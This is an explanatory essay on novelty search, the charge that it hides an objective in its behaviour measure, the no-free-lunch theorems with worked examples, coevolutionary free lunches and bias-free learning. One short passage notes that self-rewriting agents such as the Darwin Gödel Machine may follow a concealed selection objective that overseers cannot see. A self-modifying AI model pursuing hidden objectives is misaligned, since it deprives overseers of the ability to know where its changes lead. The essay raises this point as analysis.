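# No-free-lunch theorems, inductive bias and the possibility of search without an objective

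## What is search without an objective, and what is the charge against it?

Many problems in computing take the form of a search, in which an algorithm tries candidates from a large set of possible solutions until it finds one that will do. Programmers usually guide the algorithm with a score that rises as the candidates get better. In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley of the University of Central Florida proposed rewarding candidates only for behaving differently from earlier ones, instead of using such a score. They called this method novelty search and presented it as a simple route to open-ended search, which keeps producing new and interesting things without a fixed end point.

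Critics answer that the designer has only moved the objective to a less visible place. Both the method and the criticism relate to the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of mathematical results about whether any search algorithm can beat the others across all problems.

### A robot in a maze

Lehman and Stanley first tried their idea on a simulated robot in a two-dimensional maze. A small neural network, a set of connected units, turns sensor readings into commands for the robot. Six sensors measure the distance to the nearest obstacle, four more detect the direction of the goal, and two outputs turn the robot and push it forward. The robot has 400 time steps to get from a starting point to the goal. The algorithm searches for a network that can steer the robot there, rather than for a route through the maze.

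The *search space* is the set of candidates that a search could examine, here every network that the algorithm could build. An evolutionary algorithm moves through this space by keeping a population of candidates (250 in this experiment), scoring each one, copying the high scorers with small random changes, and repeating. An *objective function* is a fixed rule that gives each candidate a score, which the search tries to raise or lower. In evolutionary computing, it is usually called a fitness function. For the maze, the rule was $f = b - d$, where $d$ is the distance from the robot's final position to the goal and $b$ is a constant, 300, that keeps the scores positive. Because the rule is fixed, a robot that stops 40 units from the goal scores 260 whether it appears early or late in the search.

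The *target* is the set of candidates that someone would count as success, whether or not the search has access to that information. In the maze, it consists of all networks that bring the robot within five units of the goal. An experimenter can have a target in mind but score candidates by something else, as novelty search requires.

*Inductive bias*, or bias for short, is whatever makes a learner or a search favour some outcomes over others beyond what the data require. An objective function is one source of bias among several. The evolutionary algorithm in the maze experiments, NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), starts from small networks and adds units and connections, so it reaches simple controllers before complicated ones, whatever score the experimenter uses.

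In novelty search, the *behaviour space* consists of the features by which the search compares candidates, together with a measure of the distance between them. Lehman and Stanley recorded only the point where each robot stopped, so two quite different networks that leave the robot at the same point count as one behaviour. This shrinks the problem a great deal, because the maze floor is limited in size, while the search space has no practical limit, since NEAT can always add another connection. The *archive* is the stored record of earlier candidates against which the search measures novelty.

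### Deception

Scoring robots by how close they get to the goal can trap the search. Suppose a dead end stops 20 units short of the goal, behind a wall, and the only real route first leads to a point 90 units from the goal. A robot in the dead end scores higher than one at that point, so the algorithm breeds from the first and discards the second. After some generations, most of the population sits against the wall, and selection keeps it there because any small change lowers a robot's score. Such a spot is a *local optimum*, and an objective function is *deceptive* when following it leads there.

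In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) compare a search misled by its objective to a Chinese finger trap, which tightens when the fingers pull apart and loosens only when they push together. They also describe a two-legged robot learning to walk. Its first attempts all end in a fall, so a score for distance travelled favours whichever robot falls the farthest, which has little to do with taking a step. They loosely define a problem as deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not solve it in a reasonable time, whereas David Goldberg's older definition (1987) concerned small genetic building blocks that mislead when combined. The loose definition comes close to making the objective function at fault by definition. As Lehman and Stanley acknowledge, where the dead ends lie also depends on how the algorithm encodes its candidates and what its random changes can do.

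Researchers already had ways to deal with misleading scores, such as keeping the population diverse, using several scores at once, or leading the search through a sequence of easier tasks. Lehman and Stanley object that a diverse population is still guided by a score that may mislead it. Designing a sequence of tasks requires knowing the *stepping stones* in advance, the intermediate candidates from which a success will later descend, and nobody knows these for an ambitious goal.

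### Novelty search, step by step

*Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)* (2022) describes novelty search as a standard evolutionary algorithm with the fitness function replaced by a measure of novelty.

1. Run the candidate: let the robot drive for its 400 steps.
2. Record its behaviour, here the point where it stopped.
3. Find the $k$ nearest behaviours in the current population and the archive, and average the distances to them. This average is the candidate's score.
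4. If the score passes a threshold, store the behaviour in the archive.
5. Breed from the highest scorers and begin again.

In symbols, the score of a candidate $x$ is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbour of $x$. (The published formula starts the sum at $i = 0$, which would add up $k+1$ terms; the surrounding text makes it plain that Lehman and Stanley mean an average over $k$ neighbours.)

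In a maze that is a single corridor, one number gives a robot's final position. Suppose earlier robots stopped at 0, 1 and 2, a new robot stops at 10, and $k = 2$. Its nearest neighbours are at 2 and 1, at distances of 8 and 9, so it scores $(8 + 9)/2 = 8.5$. A robot stopping at 1.5 would have scored only 0.5. If the search archives the robot at 10 and a second robot stops there, the second robot's nearest neighbours are at 10 and 2, so it scores 4. Once the search archives the second robot too, a third robot at 10 scores 0. The objective function would have given all three the same score.

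In the 2008 experiment, Lehman and Stanley set $k$ to 15 and started the threshold at 3.0. The threshold fell by 5 per cent if 2,500 evaluations passed without a new entry in the archive, and rose by 20 per cent if more than four entries arrived in that span. Every robot also had a 0.1 per cent chance of entering the archive regardless of its score.

The 2011 journal version squares the distances, which can change which candidates breed. Suppose one candidate's two nearest neighbours are both 5 away, and another's are 1 and 8 away. The first scores higher on average distance, 5 to 4.5, but the second scores higher on average squared distance, 32.5 to 25. Neither version of the formula includes the goal. The experimenter uses the goal only to check each candidate and decide when to stop.

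### What Stanley and Lehman claim

Lehman and Stanley's central thesis in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011) is that most ambitious objectives are poor guides to how to reach them, because the stepping stones tend not to resemble what they lead to. One of our ancestors, for example, was a flatworm that looked nothing like a human. On Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures by choosing the ones they like, users arrived at recognisable cars, faces and butterflies mostly from parent pictures that did not resemble them, and users who set out to breed a particular kind of image often failed. Because nobody can tell in advance which stepping stones matter, the search uses novelty as a stand-in, keeping whatever is unlike what it has already found and building on that.

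The more surprising part of the thesis is that search without an objective can reach a goal more often than search aimed at it, as it did on the harder of Stanley and Lehman's two mazes. The journal paper ends with the line "To achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them." Their 2015 book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, extends the argument to science funding and children's education, well beyond what experiments with simulated robots can support on their own.

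Lehman and Stanley are more careful about the algorithm than the slogan suggests. They deny that novelty search is a random walk, because it explicitly maximises a quantity and its archive keeps it from returning to old ground. When they ran the same algorithm with random scores as a check, it did much worse. They also deny that the method is a cure-all. It doesn't tend to refine a solution once it has found one, so they suggest handing its discoveries to an ordinary objective-based search for tuning. They warn readers against concluding that novelty search is "better" than searching for the objective. In passages from their book collected in FoAM's reading notes, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, they accept that objectives work well when the goal is only a stepping stone away, and they describe a third way between following an objective and wandering aimlessly.

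### The hidden-objective critique

A critic can accept all these statements and still ask where the distance function came from. Someone has to decide which differences count before novelty search can start. For the maze, Lehman and Stanley chose the robot's final position because, they explained, what matters in this task is reaching a certain location. If they had instead recorded how many times the robot turned on the spot, a robot could have kept scoring as novel by spinning a little more each time, with no pressure to leave the start. The formula doesn't contain the goal's coordinates, but its $\mathrm{dist}$ term builds in the knowledge that location matters in this task.

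Later users of the method treat this as normal practice. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) advises experimenters to capture the aspects of behaviour relevant to the task, and adds that this often requires knowing which features help to solve it. According to *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014), novelty search can perform poorly when the behaviour space is vast or has dimensions unrelated to the task.

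The fullest scholarly statement of the complaint comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. In *Agent Spaces*, Raisbeck, Allen and Lee (2021) argue that the region a novelty search explores, the diversity it achieves and the reward it obtains all depend on the beliefs of the person who wrote the behaviour function. Lehman and Stanley had advised that the measure of novelty, like a fitness function, "must be fitted to the domain". Raisbeck and colleagues reply that following this advice makes it virtually impossible to separate the algorithm from the problem or from the practitioner. This is a charge of subjectivity. To establish a hidden objective, a critic must also show that the beliefs that shaped the measure were beliefs about what would succeed. Lehman and Stanley's own explanation shows this for the maze, but elsewhere a critic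 would have to show it case by case.

The design of the task can also contain information about the goal. The maze has outer walls, which keep the number of possible stopping points small, and four of the robot's sensors indicate the direction of the goal. The comparison with objective-based search is still fair, because both methods used the same robot in the same maze, but it is harder to say that the set-up as a whole contained no information about the goal.

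*What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) points out that agents exploring without a fixed goal still need some notion of what is interesting. A number of newer agents get it by querying a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data, without comparing its answers with what people actually select. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026), a proposal for automating experiments in cognitive science, says that a fully autonomous loop requires somebody to specify an objective for discovery itself. It recommends using a critic model's judgment of what is interesting as that objective.

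In its strongest form, the charge is as much about what explains a search's success as about whether "without an objective" is the right description. The critic says that if a search finds valuable things without aiming at them, its measure, its judge or its domain already favoured them. On this view, the search succeeds because of knowledge someone put in, and its success will not carry over to a problem where nobody has that knowledge.

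### The dilemma

Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that the novelty metric biases the search, though in a fundamentally different way from a fitness function. In 2008 they likened changing the behaviour space to the way researchers adjust an objective function. They also cite David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorems for search as showing that no general cure for deception can exist. A critic can use the same theorems to argue that if no method does well on every problem, any method that does well on some problems, including novelty search, must suit those problems.

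If the theorems imply that every successful search must favour some outcomes over others, then there may be no useful search that is "objective-free" in the sense of favouring nothing. But the objective-based methods the critic prefers would favour some outcomes too, through their encoding, random changes and starting population as well as through a score that somebody had to choose. Even the general-purpose measure of behaviour that Raisbeck and colleagues discuss, which compares agents by their actions in a set of situations, needs someone to pick the situations and weight them. A charge that applies to every search gives no reason to distrust search without an objective in particular.

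Both sides therefore need a distinction that the word "bias" alone does not provide. The defender has to explain why a bias towards stopping in different places is not an objective. Lehman and Stanley attempt this by arguing that novelty favours no fixed part of the search space. The critic has to say what is wrong with novelty search that is not equally wrong with every other search method, perhaps that its bias is narrower than its advocates admit, or that they leave it out of their account.

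The answer matters for AI agents that rewrite their own code, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Such a system keeps an archive of its earlier versions and uses some rule to choose which to build on. If that rule amounts to a concealed objective, overseers learn little about where the rewriting is heading from being told that the process is open-ended.

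## What do the no-free-lunch theorems prove?

The claim that a successful search must already suit its problem rests on a theorem that Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. Averaged over every possible problem on a given search space, all search algorithms perform equally well, so none does better than random sampling. How far this applies to novelty search, or to any search that someone would actually run, depends on the conditions of the theorem.

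### The theorem and its conditions

Wolpert and Macready define a *problem* as an objective function. A target can also be expressed as an objective function by giving every candidate in the target a score of 1 and all others 0, so that reaching the target means finding a candidate that scores 1. We can therefore ask how well novelty search does on a problem, even though it ignores the problem's scores when choosing what to try next.

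Both the search space and the set of possible scores must be finite, as they are on any digital computer. With $N$ candidates and $K$ possible scores, there are $K^N$ problems. Three candidates with scores of 0 or 1 give 8 problems, and thirty candidates with scores from 1 to 10 give $10^{30}$.

A search algorithm is a rule that takes the candidates sampled so far, together with their scores, and picks one that it has not yet sampled. Evolutionary algorithms fit this description, and so does simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts worse candidates to escape local optima. Methods that use the problem's internal structure do not fit, such as those that abandon a half-built solution when the part already built rules out a good enough score. Real programs often return to old candidates, so Wolpert and Macready count only distinct ones.

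Performance must depend only on the list of scores that the search has collected. The best score among the first $m$ samples qualifies, while running time does not. The average then gives every problem the same weight. In symbols, for any two algorithms $A_1$ and $A_2$,

$$\sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, A_1) = \sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, A_2),$$

where $d_m^y$ is the ordered list of the first $m$ scores and the sum runs over all $K^N$ problems. Each side adds up, over all problems, the probability of collecting one particular list.

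Wolpert and Macready extend the result to algorithms that make random choices, and to objective functions that change during the search, provided that one averages over all the ways they could change. The extension doesn't cover novelty scores, because they change in response to what the search has already sampled.

### Why it is true

The proof is a counting argument. After a search has sampled $m$ candidates, $K^{N-m}$ problems agree with the scores it has collected, since each of the other $N-m$ candidates can still have any of $K$ scores. For any unsampled candidate, each possible score occurs in exactly $K^{N-m-1}$ of these problems. This count doesn't depend on the scores collected so far or on which unsampled candidate is chosen.

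Each new sample splits the remaining problems into $K$ equal groups, one for each score. After $m$ samples, each of the $K^m$ possible lists of scores comes from exactly $K^{N-m}$ problems. The choice of algorithm can affect which problems produce a given list, but not how many do. Any measure of performance that depends only on the list therefore has the same average over all problems for every algorithm.

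Joseph Culberson's *On the Futility of Blind Search* gives a version that needs almost no algebra. Culberson imagines an adversary who makes up the objective function as the search goes along, drawing a random score for each new candidate. The resulting problem is drawn uniformly from all possible ones, and nothing the search does can influence the next draw.

The argument still holds if the adversary must give every candidate a different score, so that only one is best. The chance of finding the best candidate within $t$ samples is then $t$ divided by the number of candidates. There are about 1.07 billion strings of 30 binary digits, so any algorithm that takes a million samples finds the best string on fewer than one in a thousand of these problems.

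The scores need not be equally likely either. English (1996), in *Evaluation of Evolutionary and Genetic Optimizers*, compares the candidates to roulette wheels. The wheels can be biased, but if they are all biased in the same way and spin independently, a gambler's chances are the same whatever order the gambler visits them in.

### Three candidates and two scores

The smallest interesting case has three candidates, a, b and c, each with a score of 0 or 1. Two searches may each sample two candidates, and a search succeeds if it finds a 1. The fixed search samples a and then b. The adaptive search also starts with a, then samples b if a scored 1 and c if a scored 0.

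| Scores of a, b, c | Fixed search collects | Adaptive search collects |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each of the four possible lists appears exactly twice in each column, as the counting argument requires. Both searches find a 1 on 6 of the 8 problems. They differ in success on only two rows: the adaptive search wins when c alone scores 1, and the fixed search wins when b alone does. (A search that wasted its second sample on a again would succeed on only 4 of the 8, which is why the theorem leaves out repeats.)

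On the four problems in which a and b have the same score, the fixed search finds a 1 on two, because its second sample always has the same score as its first. The adaptive search finds a 1 on three. On the other four problems, where a and b differ, the fixed search succeeds on all four and the adaptive search on three. Each search therefore succeeds on six of the eight problems, but the adaptive search is the better choice for anyone who knows that a and b always have the same score.

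Those four problems resemble the robot in the maze. Suppose a and b are two networks that steer the robot to the same spot, so that they must either both reach the goal or both miss it. A search that cared only about trying different behaviours would sample a and then c, without looking at the scores at all, and it would also succeed on three of the four. It does so because whoever set it up counted a and b as the same behaviour, and on these problems they were right to. (Real novelty search has to run a network to learn its behaviour, so it relies on something weaker, a tendency for novel parents to have novel offspring.)

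### Closure under permutation

Equal performance doesn't require an average over all problems. A set of problems is *closed under permutation* if, whenever it contains a problem, it also contains every problem that one can make by reshuffling which candidate gets which score. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed in 2001 that all algorithms perform equally over a set of problems if and only if the set is closed in this sense. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, sets out this result and the later refinements. (Metaheuristics are general-purpose search methods, evolutionary algorithms among them.)

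In the small case, reshuffling never changes how many candidates score 1, so the eight problems fall into four blocks: one problem with no 1s, three with one 1, three with two, and one with three. The two searches tie within each block. For example, each succeeds on two of the three problems with one 1.

A set is closed exactly when it consists of whole blocks. Four blocks have 15 non-empty combinations, so 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of these problems are closed, about 6 per cent. With four candidates there are five blocks and 65,535 non-empty sets, of which 31 are closed, about one in 2,000. The set of problems in which a and b score the same is not closed, because it contains the problem where only c scores 1 but not the ones where only a or only b does.

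Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint used this kind of count to argue that closed sets are so rare that the theorems will hardly ever apply. As McDermott points out, the argument doesn't work as it stands. The set of problems people want to solve is not drawn at random from all possible sets, and by this count any particular set, including the one that matters, is extremely unlikely. Igel and Toussaint made a similar claim about unequal weights. All algorithms still tie if the weights are equal within each block, but a randomly chosen set of weights has zero probability of meeting that condition. The same objection applies, since the weights of real problems aren't random.

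Taking a real class of problems and showing that it isn't closed is more convincing. McDermott does this for the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a number of cities. In his example with six cities, the best tour costs 6, the worst costs 32, and the six tours made by swapping two adjacent stops on the best tour cost 8 each. He exchanges the costs of the best and worst tours and asks whether any table of distances could produce the result.

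He reports that the equations have no solution, which is true only if distances can't be negative. The tour that now has length 32 shares each of its legs with four of the six tours around it. Without negative distances, those six tours must have a total length of at least 4 × 32 = 128, but their total is only 6 × 8 = 48. The reshuffled problem is therefore not a travelling salesman problem, so the class is not closed under reshuffling, and an algorithm could beat random sampling across the whole class.

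More generally, if a class contains only functions whose neighbouring candidates differ in score by less than the best and worst candidates do, then reshuffling the scores to put the best next to the worst gives a function outside the class. In many practical problems, neighbouring candidates have similar scores, and search methods exploit this by making small changes to good candidates.

When a set isn't closed, some pair of algorithms will differ on it, but a given pair may still tie. For example, the set containing only the two problems in which b alone or c alone scores 1 isn't closed, yet the fixed and adaptive searches each succeed on one of the two. Darrell Whitley and Jonathan Rowe generalized this in a "focused" no-free-lunch theorem, which describes the sets on which any particular group of algorithms ties. These are often much smaller than closed sets. McDermott knows of no case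 where such a set consists of problems that anyone wants to solve.

Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, checked a case of this size by computer, running all 24 fixed orders of sampling four candidates on the 16 functions that score each candidate 0 or 1. The results on the full set were consistent with the theorem. Some orders did consistently better than others on new sets that Sroka built by adding and subtracting the original functions. These new sets don't meet the theorem's conditions, so the results violate only a loose version of it.

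### Learning from examples

The no-free-lunch theorems began in supervised learning, where a program uses examples with their correct answers to predict the answers for new cases. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) presents his original results as a formal version of a worry that goes back at least to David Hume, who asked what justifies drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. The counting is the same as for search, except that the program predicts an unseen value instead of choosing where to look next.

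Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) state the result as a proposition in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Suppose a function assigns one of $k$ outputs to each of $n$ inputs, and a learner has observed the outputs for $m$ inputs. Then $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the observations, and for any unobserved input, each possible output occurs in exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of them.

Their example has 19 inputs and 19 outputs, both numbered 0 to 18. The learner observes that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11, and has to predict the output for 0. Most people would answer 0. But $19^{16}$ functions, about 288 quintillion, fit the three observations, and each of the 19 possible answers is correct for an equal share of them, about 15 quintillion. Someone who began by treating all functions as equally likely would still give each answer a probability of 1/19 after the three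 observations.

One of the rival functions is

$$f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11),$$

calculated modulo 19, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 19. The added term is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so $f_2$ fits the data perfectly, but it sends 0 to 9.

Statistical theory favours small families of functions, because a rule from a small family is unlikely to fit the examples by luck. This preference does not settle the choice between $f_1(x) = x$ and $f_2$, even if $f_2$ looks like a complicated cubic made up to fit the data. The function $f_1$ belongs to the family of straight lines $a_1x + a_0$, which has only 361 members, but Ebtekar and colleagues point out that $f_2$ also belongs to a family of 361, the functions $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$. A learner that uses the straight lines does well if the truth is $f_1$ and badly if it is $f_2$, and one that uses the cubics does the reverse.

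Nobody would choose the cubic family without first seeing the data, which is a fair objection to $f_2$. But the objection relies on what people would find natural before looking, and the three observations don't contain that information.

The theorem for supervised learning covers only errors on inputs the learner has not observed, since a learner could otherwise get credit for memorising its examples. It also holds only for certain ways of scoring errors. Within those limits, no method for predicting unseen cases has an advantage over any other without an assumption about which functions are likely.

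### Performance as fit

The theorems are easiest to use once one lets the weights on the problems vary. Write $P(f)$ for the probability that $f$ is the problem at hand, and let $s_A(f)$ be 1 if algorithm $A$ succeeds on $f$ and 0 if it fails. The overall chance of success is

$$\sum_f P(f)\, s_A(f).$$

This is an *inner product*, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. One list describes only the algorithm, and the other describes only the world. An algorithm performs well to the extent that the two lists align. Wolpert treats this formula as the core of the subject. His version is also an inner product, but it gives the probability of any level of performance.

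In the small case, each search's list has six 1s and two 0s. With equal weights on all eight problems, only the number of 1s matters, so both searches score 6/8. With unequal weights, the positions of the 1s matter too. Suppose a and b have the same score with probability $p$, spread evenly over the problems where their scores match, and the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other problems. The fixed search then succeeds with probability $1 - p/2$, and the adaptive search with probability 3/4 whatever $p$ is. If $p$ is 0.9, the adaptive search leads 0.75 to 0.55. If $p$ is 0.1, the fixed search leads 0.95 to 0.75. They tie when $p$ is 1/2, as it is under equal weights.

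Wolpert uses a uniform distribution over all possible functions as a tool for comparing algorithms, much as one might use a level surface to compare the heights of two objects. He writes that the theorems should "in no sense" be read as advocating such a distribution. People often misread them this way and object that the real world is obviously not a uniform mix of functions, which Wolpert accepts.

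He adds that the world's not being uniform does not, on its own, favour any algorithm. Either search could be the better one if $p$ isn't one half, so someone who knows only that still has no reason to pick the adaptive search. Wolpert proves more generally that the algorithms tie again if one averages over all possible distributions $P(f)$ instead of over all problems.

Wolpert and Macready draw the practical conclusion that structure in a class of problems justifies a choice of algorithm only if someone knows the structure and builds it into the algorithm. Their example is the travelling salesman problem, for which years of research have produced algorithms that match the kinds of tour researchers care about, although nobody has written down the distribution those algorithms match.

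### Can practitioners ignore the theorems?

McDermott argues that in many common situations they can. He accepts the mathematics and disputes what people infer from it.

Part of his case is that each theorem concerns a single search space, so an algorithm's success at planning tours implies nothing about how well it will fit formulas to data, where the candidates are of a different kind. Even within one space, the problems on which an algorithm does worse than random sampling may be ones that nobody will ever pose. He cites researchers who found that different algorithms won in 42 traffic simulation experiments and took this as proof of the theorem. The results didn't prove it, because 42 experiments are far from forming a closed set.

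He also rejects the advice that one must tailor an algorithm to each application. Over decades of trial and error, researchers have kept the general-purpose methods that worked and dropped the others. On his account, the surviving methods now suit a large, ill-defined class of problems that people want to solve. Users don't have to be able to describe that class, since an algorithm's performance doesn't depend on what its user knows. The theorems rule out an algorithm that beats random sampling on all problems, but not one that beats it on all the problems that arise in practice, though he thinks such an algorithm is unlikely to exist.

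His deeper argument for why problems that arise in practice should have usable structure is based on the *anthropic principle*, the idea that the universe we observe must be one in which observers could arise. Evolution would not have worked if small changes to an organism's genes were as harmful as rewriting them at random. Since we exist, we live in a world where similar things tend to have similar outcomes, and search methods that rely on this will tend to work.

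This is a good explanation of why search has worked so far, but it leaves two gaps. The first is that it relies on structure in general, whereas an algorithm needs a particular kind. McDermott himself describes the "almost no free lunch" theorem, by Droste, Jansen and Wegener, which shows that assuming problems to be simple is not enough to guarantee that an algorithm does well. Exchanging the scores of a well-behaved function's best and worst candidates makes the function hardly any harder to describe, but a search that climbs towards better scores now heads for the wrong place. McDermott replies that such functions look contrived and that we may take comfort that they seldom come up. This is plausible, but it is an appeal to experience.

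The other gap concerns the future, since our existence is evidence only that the world has been orderly up to now. Wolpert imagines two scientists who use different methods to form theories from the same data. Many possible universes would have produced those data, and the scientists live in one of them. The method that predicts better in some of these universes predicts worse in the others, and neither scientist can tell from the data which kind they live in. The anthropic principle does not settle this, because observers could have arisen in all of these universes.

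The two sides are mostly answering different questions. McDermott asks whether an algorithm will do well, and it will if it suits the problem. Wolpert asks what justifies expecting it to do well, which requires a reason to believe that it suits the problem. English drew a similar distinction when he corrected his own 1996 paper. He had written that a search algorithm carries prior information about the problems it is good at, but in a preface he added later, he calls this incoherent. A toolmaker who has studied a task can shape a tool to suit it, but this gives the tool a bias rather than knowledge. Showing that the theorems don't apply to a case means that a justification for the bias may be possible, but doesn't provide one.

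Critics of novelty search can fairly say that it suits the mazes on which it beats random sampling, but they can't use the theorems to predict that it will fail on some other real task. They would need evidence about that task.

### Where some lunches are free

Some situations fall outside the theorems, a few of them because of how performance is measured. When engineers optimise several things at once, such as strength and weight, they often judge an algorithm only by comparing its results with another's. David Corne and Joshua Knowles showed that algorithms can then differ in average performance. Wolpert and Macready also note that algorithms with equal average performance can carry different risks. One algorithm may beat another by a wide margin on a few problems and lose to it by small margins on many, without ever losing badly. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid very bad results would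 have a reason to prefer it, whatever the distribution of problems.

The most important exception for open-ended search is *coevolution*, in which candidates get their scores from contests with one another. Wolpert and Macready, in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, study *self-play*, where players train together to produce a champion, who then faces an outside opponent. They measure the champion by its worst possible result, assuming that the opponent will find the most damaging reply.

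Their smallest example is a game in which the champion has two moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and the champion's payoff is either 1/2 or 1. There are four combinations of move and reply, and so 16 possible payoff tables. A move's *guarantee* is the lower of its two payoffs. A given move guarantees 1 only if both its payoffs are 1, which happens in a quarter of the tables.

Suppose training tries one reply against each move, and move 1 pays 1/2 while move 2 pays 1. Move 1's guarantee must be 1/2, because the other reply can't raise it. Move 2's guarantee depends on the untried reply and is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1, so it averages 3/4 and move 2 is the better choice. Across all 16 payoff tables, a rule that always picks the move with the higher expected guarantee averages 11/16, while a rule that always picks the move with the lower one averages 9/16. Both rules learn the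 same things in training, and no assumption about which tables are likely favours either rule.

A free lunch exists here because the measure of performance depends on replies that training never tried. The original theorem covers only measures calculated from the scores already collected. In this setting, a low score in training limits the payoff a move can guarantee, whatever the untried payoffs turn out to be, so the training results give some information about how the champion will perform later.

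The method of training also matters. In the same small game, trying both replies to a single move and then choosing sensibly averages 23/32, against 22/32 for trying one reply to each move and 20/32 for no training. Wolpert and Macready work out the general case in which the number of moves, the number of replies to each move and the number of training games are all equal, and payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. As the game grows, trying every reply to one move raises the expected guarantee by about 37 per cent over no training, while trying one reply to each move barely raises it.

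The advantage remains even if the opponent is imperfect. When Wolpert and Macready let the opponent know only a quarter of the payoffs in the small game, move 2 in the example above was still ahead by the same amount.

These gains are modest. With 100 moves and 100 replies to each, a 37 per cent gain raises the expected guarantee from about 0.010 to about 0.014. The proof shows that one algorithm does better on average, although the paper in places describes it as superior on every problem. With more than two possible payoffs, the sensible rule will sometimes pick the worse move.

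An open-ended system that sets agents against one another could use this result if it chose a champion from time to time and judged it by its worst contest. It would then have reason to prefer some ways of training and choosing over others, without assuming anything about the game. But someone must first decide to score every champion by its worst contest, and an open-ended search is supposed to do without a fixed score.

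The advantage disappears if nobody chooses a champion. Wolpert and Macready model natural coevolution as a process in which the agents' strategies and population shares keep changing, with no final contest. They show that the original theorem still holds if the system never returns exactly to an earlier state, which they think is a reasonable approximation for real biology. Averaged over all the ways that contests could affect the population, every set of rules by which the agents pick their strategies does equally well. An open-ended system that works like this therefore gets no free lunch from pitting its agents against each other. To do better than average, it needs contests that happen to reward the kinds of agent its rules tend to produce.

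## Must every search favour some outcomes over others?

The no-free-lunch theorems show that search algorithms perform equally well on average over all problems. They leave open whether a search could avoid favouring any outcome. Mitchell (1980) addressed this question for learning programs before the theorems were published, arguing in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* that a learner with no bias cannot go beyond its training data.

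### A learner without bias

Mitchell defined bias as any basis for preferring one generalization to another, other than consistency with the examples. Gordon and desJardins quote this definition in a survey of ways to select a bias, then widen it to cover any factor that influences which hypotheses a learner defines or selects.

A learner needs an inductive bias to predict cases it hasn't seen. Suppose a hidden rule labels each of the eight strings of three binary digits, from 000 to 111, "yes" or "no", and the learner sees that 000 is a no, 001 a yes and 111 a no. Thirty-two rules still fit these labels. For each unseen string, 16 of them give "yes" and 16 give "no", so a learner that treats all 32 rules alike has no basis for predicting either label.

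Now suppose the learner considers only rules that label a string by its number of ones. Since 001 is a yes, it predicts yes for 010 and 100, which it hasn't seen, although it still can't label the three strings with two ones. Both predictions are right if the hidden rule does depend on the number of ones. If the rule is instead "yes for strings that end in 01", the three examples have the same labels but both predictions are wrong.

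The biases Mitchell had in mind included knowledge of the subject, a preference for simple hypotheses, and awareness of how people will use the results. His argument concerns what a learner can conclude from its examples, so it doesn't rely on averaging performance over all problems.

A search has to sample something next, whereas a learner with no basis for a prediction can decline to make one. The closest a search can come to being neutral is therefore to pick at random, with equal chances for every candidate.

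### Bias as a number

*The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (Montañez, Hayase and colleagues, 2019) turns Mitchell's argument into a set of theorems about search. It describes a search problem by its search space $\Omega$, its target, and an *information resource* $F$, which supplies whatever the search can learn about the candidates. For a learner, $F$ is the training data. In the maze, objective-based search would use the distance-based score as $F$, and novelty search would use the record of where each robot stopped.

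At each step, the search has some probability of sampling each candidate next. Montañez and colleagues average these probabilities over the whole run, over all the ways the run could go, and over all the information resources that the search might receive. Each candidate ends up with a share of the sampling, and the shares add up to 1. The search's bias towards a target is the combined share of the target's members, minus the share they would have under uniform random sampling:

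$$\mathrm{Bias}(\mathcal{D}, t) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\,t^\top \overline{P}_F\,\right] - \frac{k}{|\Omega|}.$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which the information resource comes, $\overline{P}_F$ is the list of shares when the search uses $F$, and $t$ is a list with a 1 for each of the $k$ candidates in the target and a 0 for every other candidate. The first term is an inner product like Wolpert's, but one of its lists describes a target instead of a distribution of problems.

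Suppose a search picks one of four candidates, a, b, c and d, with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Uniform sampling would pick a member of any given pair half the time. The search picks a or b with probability 0.8, so its bias towards the target {a, b} is 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3. Its bias towards {c, d} is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3.

This number is broader than Mitchell's notion of bias because it combines the algorithm's preferences with the information in the data. An algorithm that climbs towards higher-scoring candidates has a large positive bias towards a target if most of the scoring functions it might receive peak inside that target. It has little or no bias if the peaks are spread evenly over all the candidates. Mitchell would say that the algorithm is following its data in both cases, so a positive bias need not come from a prejudice that the programmer built in.

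### The futility theorem

According to the futility theorem, a search with zero bias towards a target samples that target exactly as often as uniform random sampling does. The proof is short because the theorem follows from rearranging the definition of bias. The probability of success equals the bias plus $k/|\Omega|$, so when the bias is zero, it is $k/|\Omega|$.

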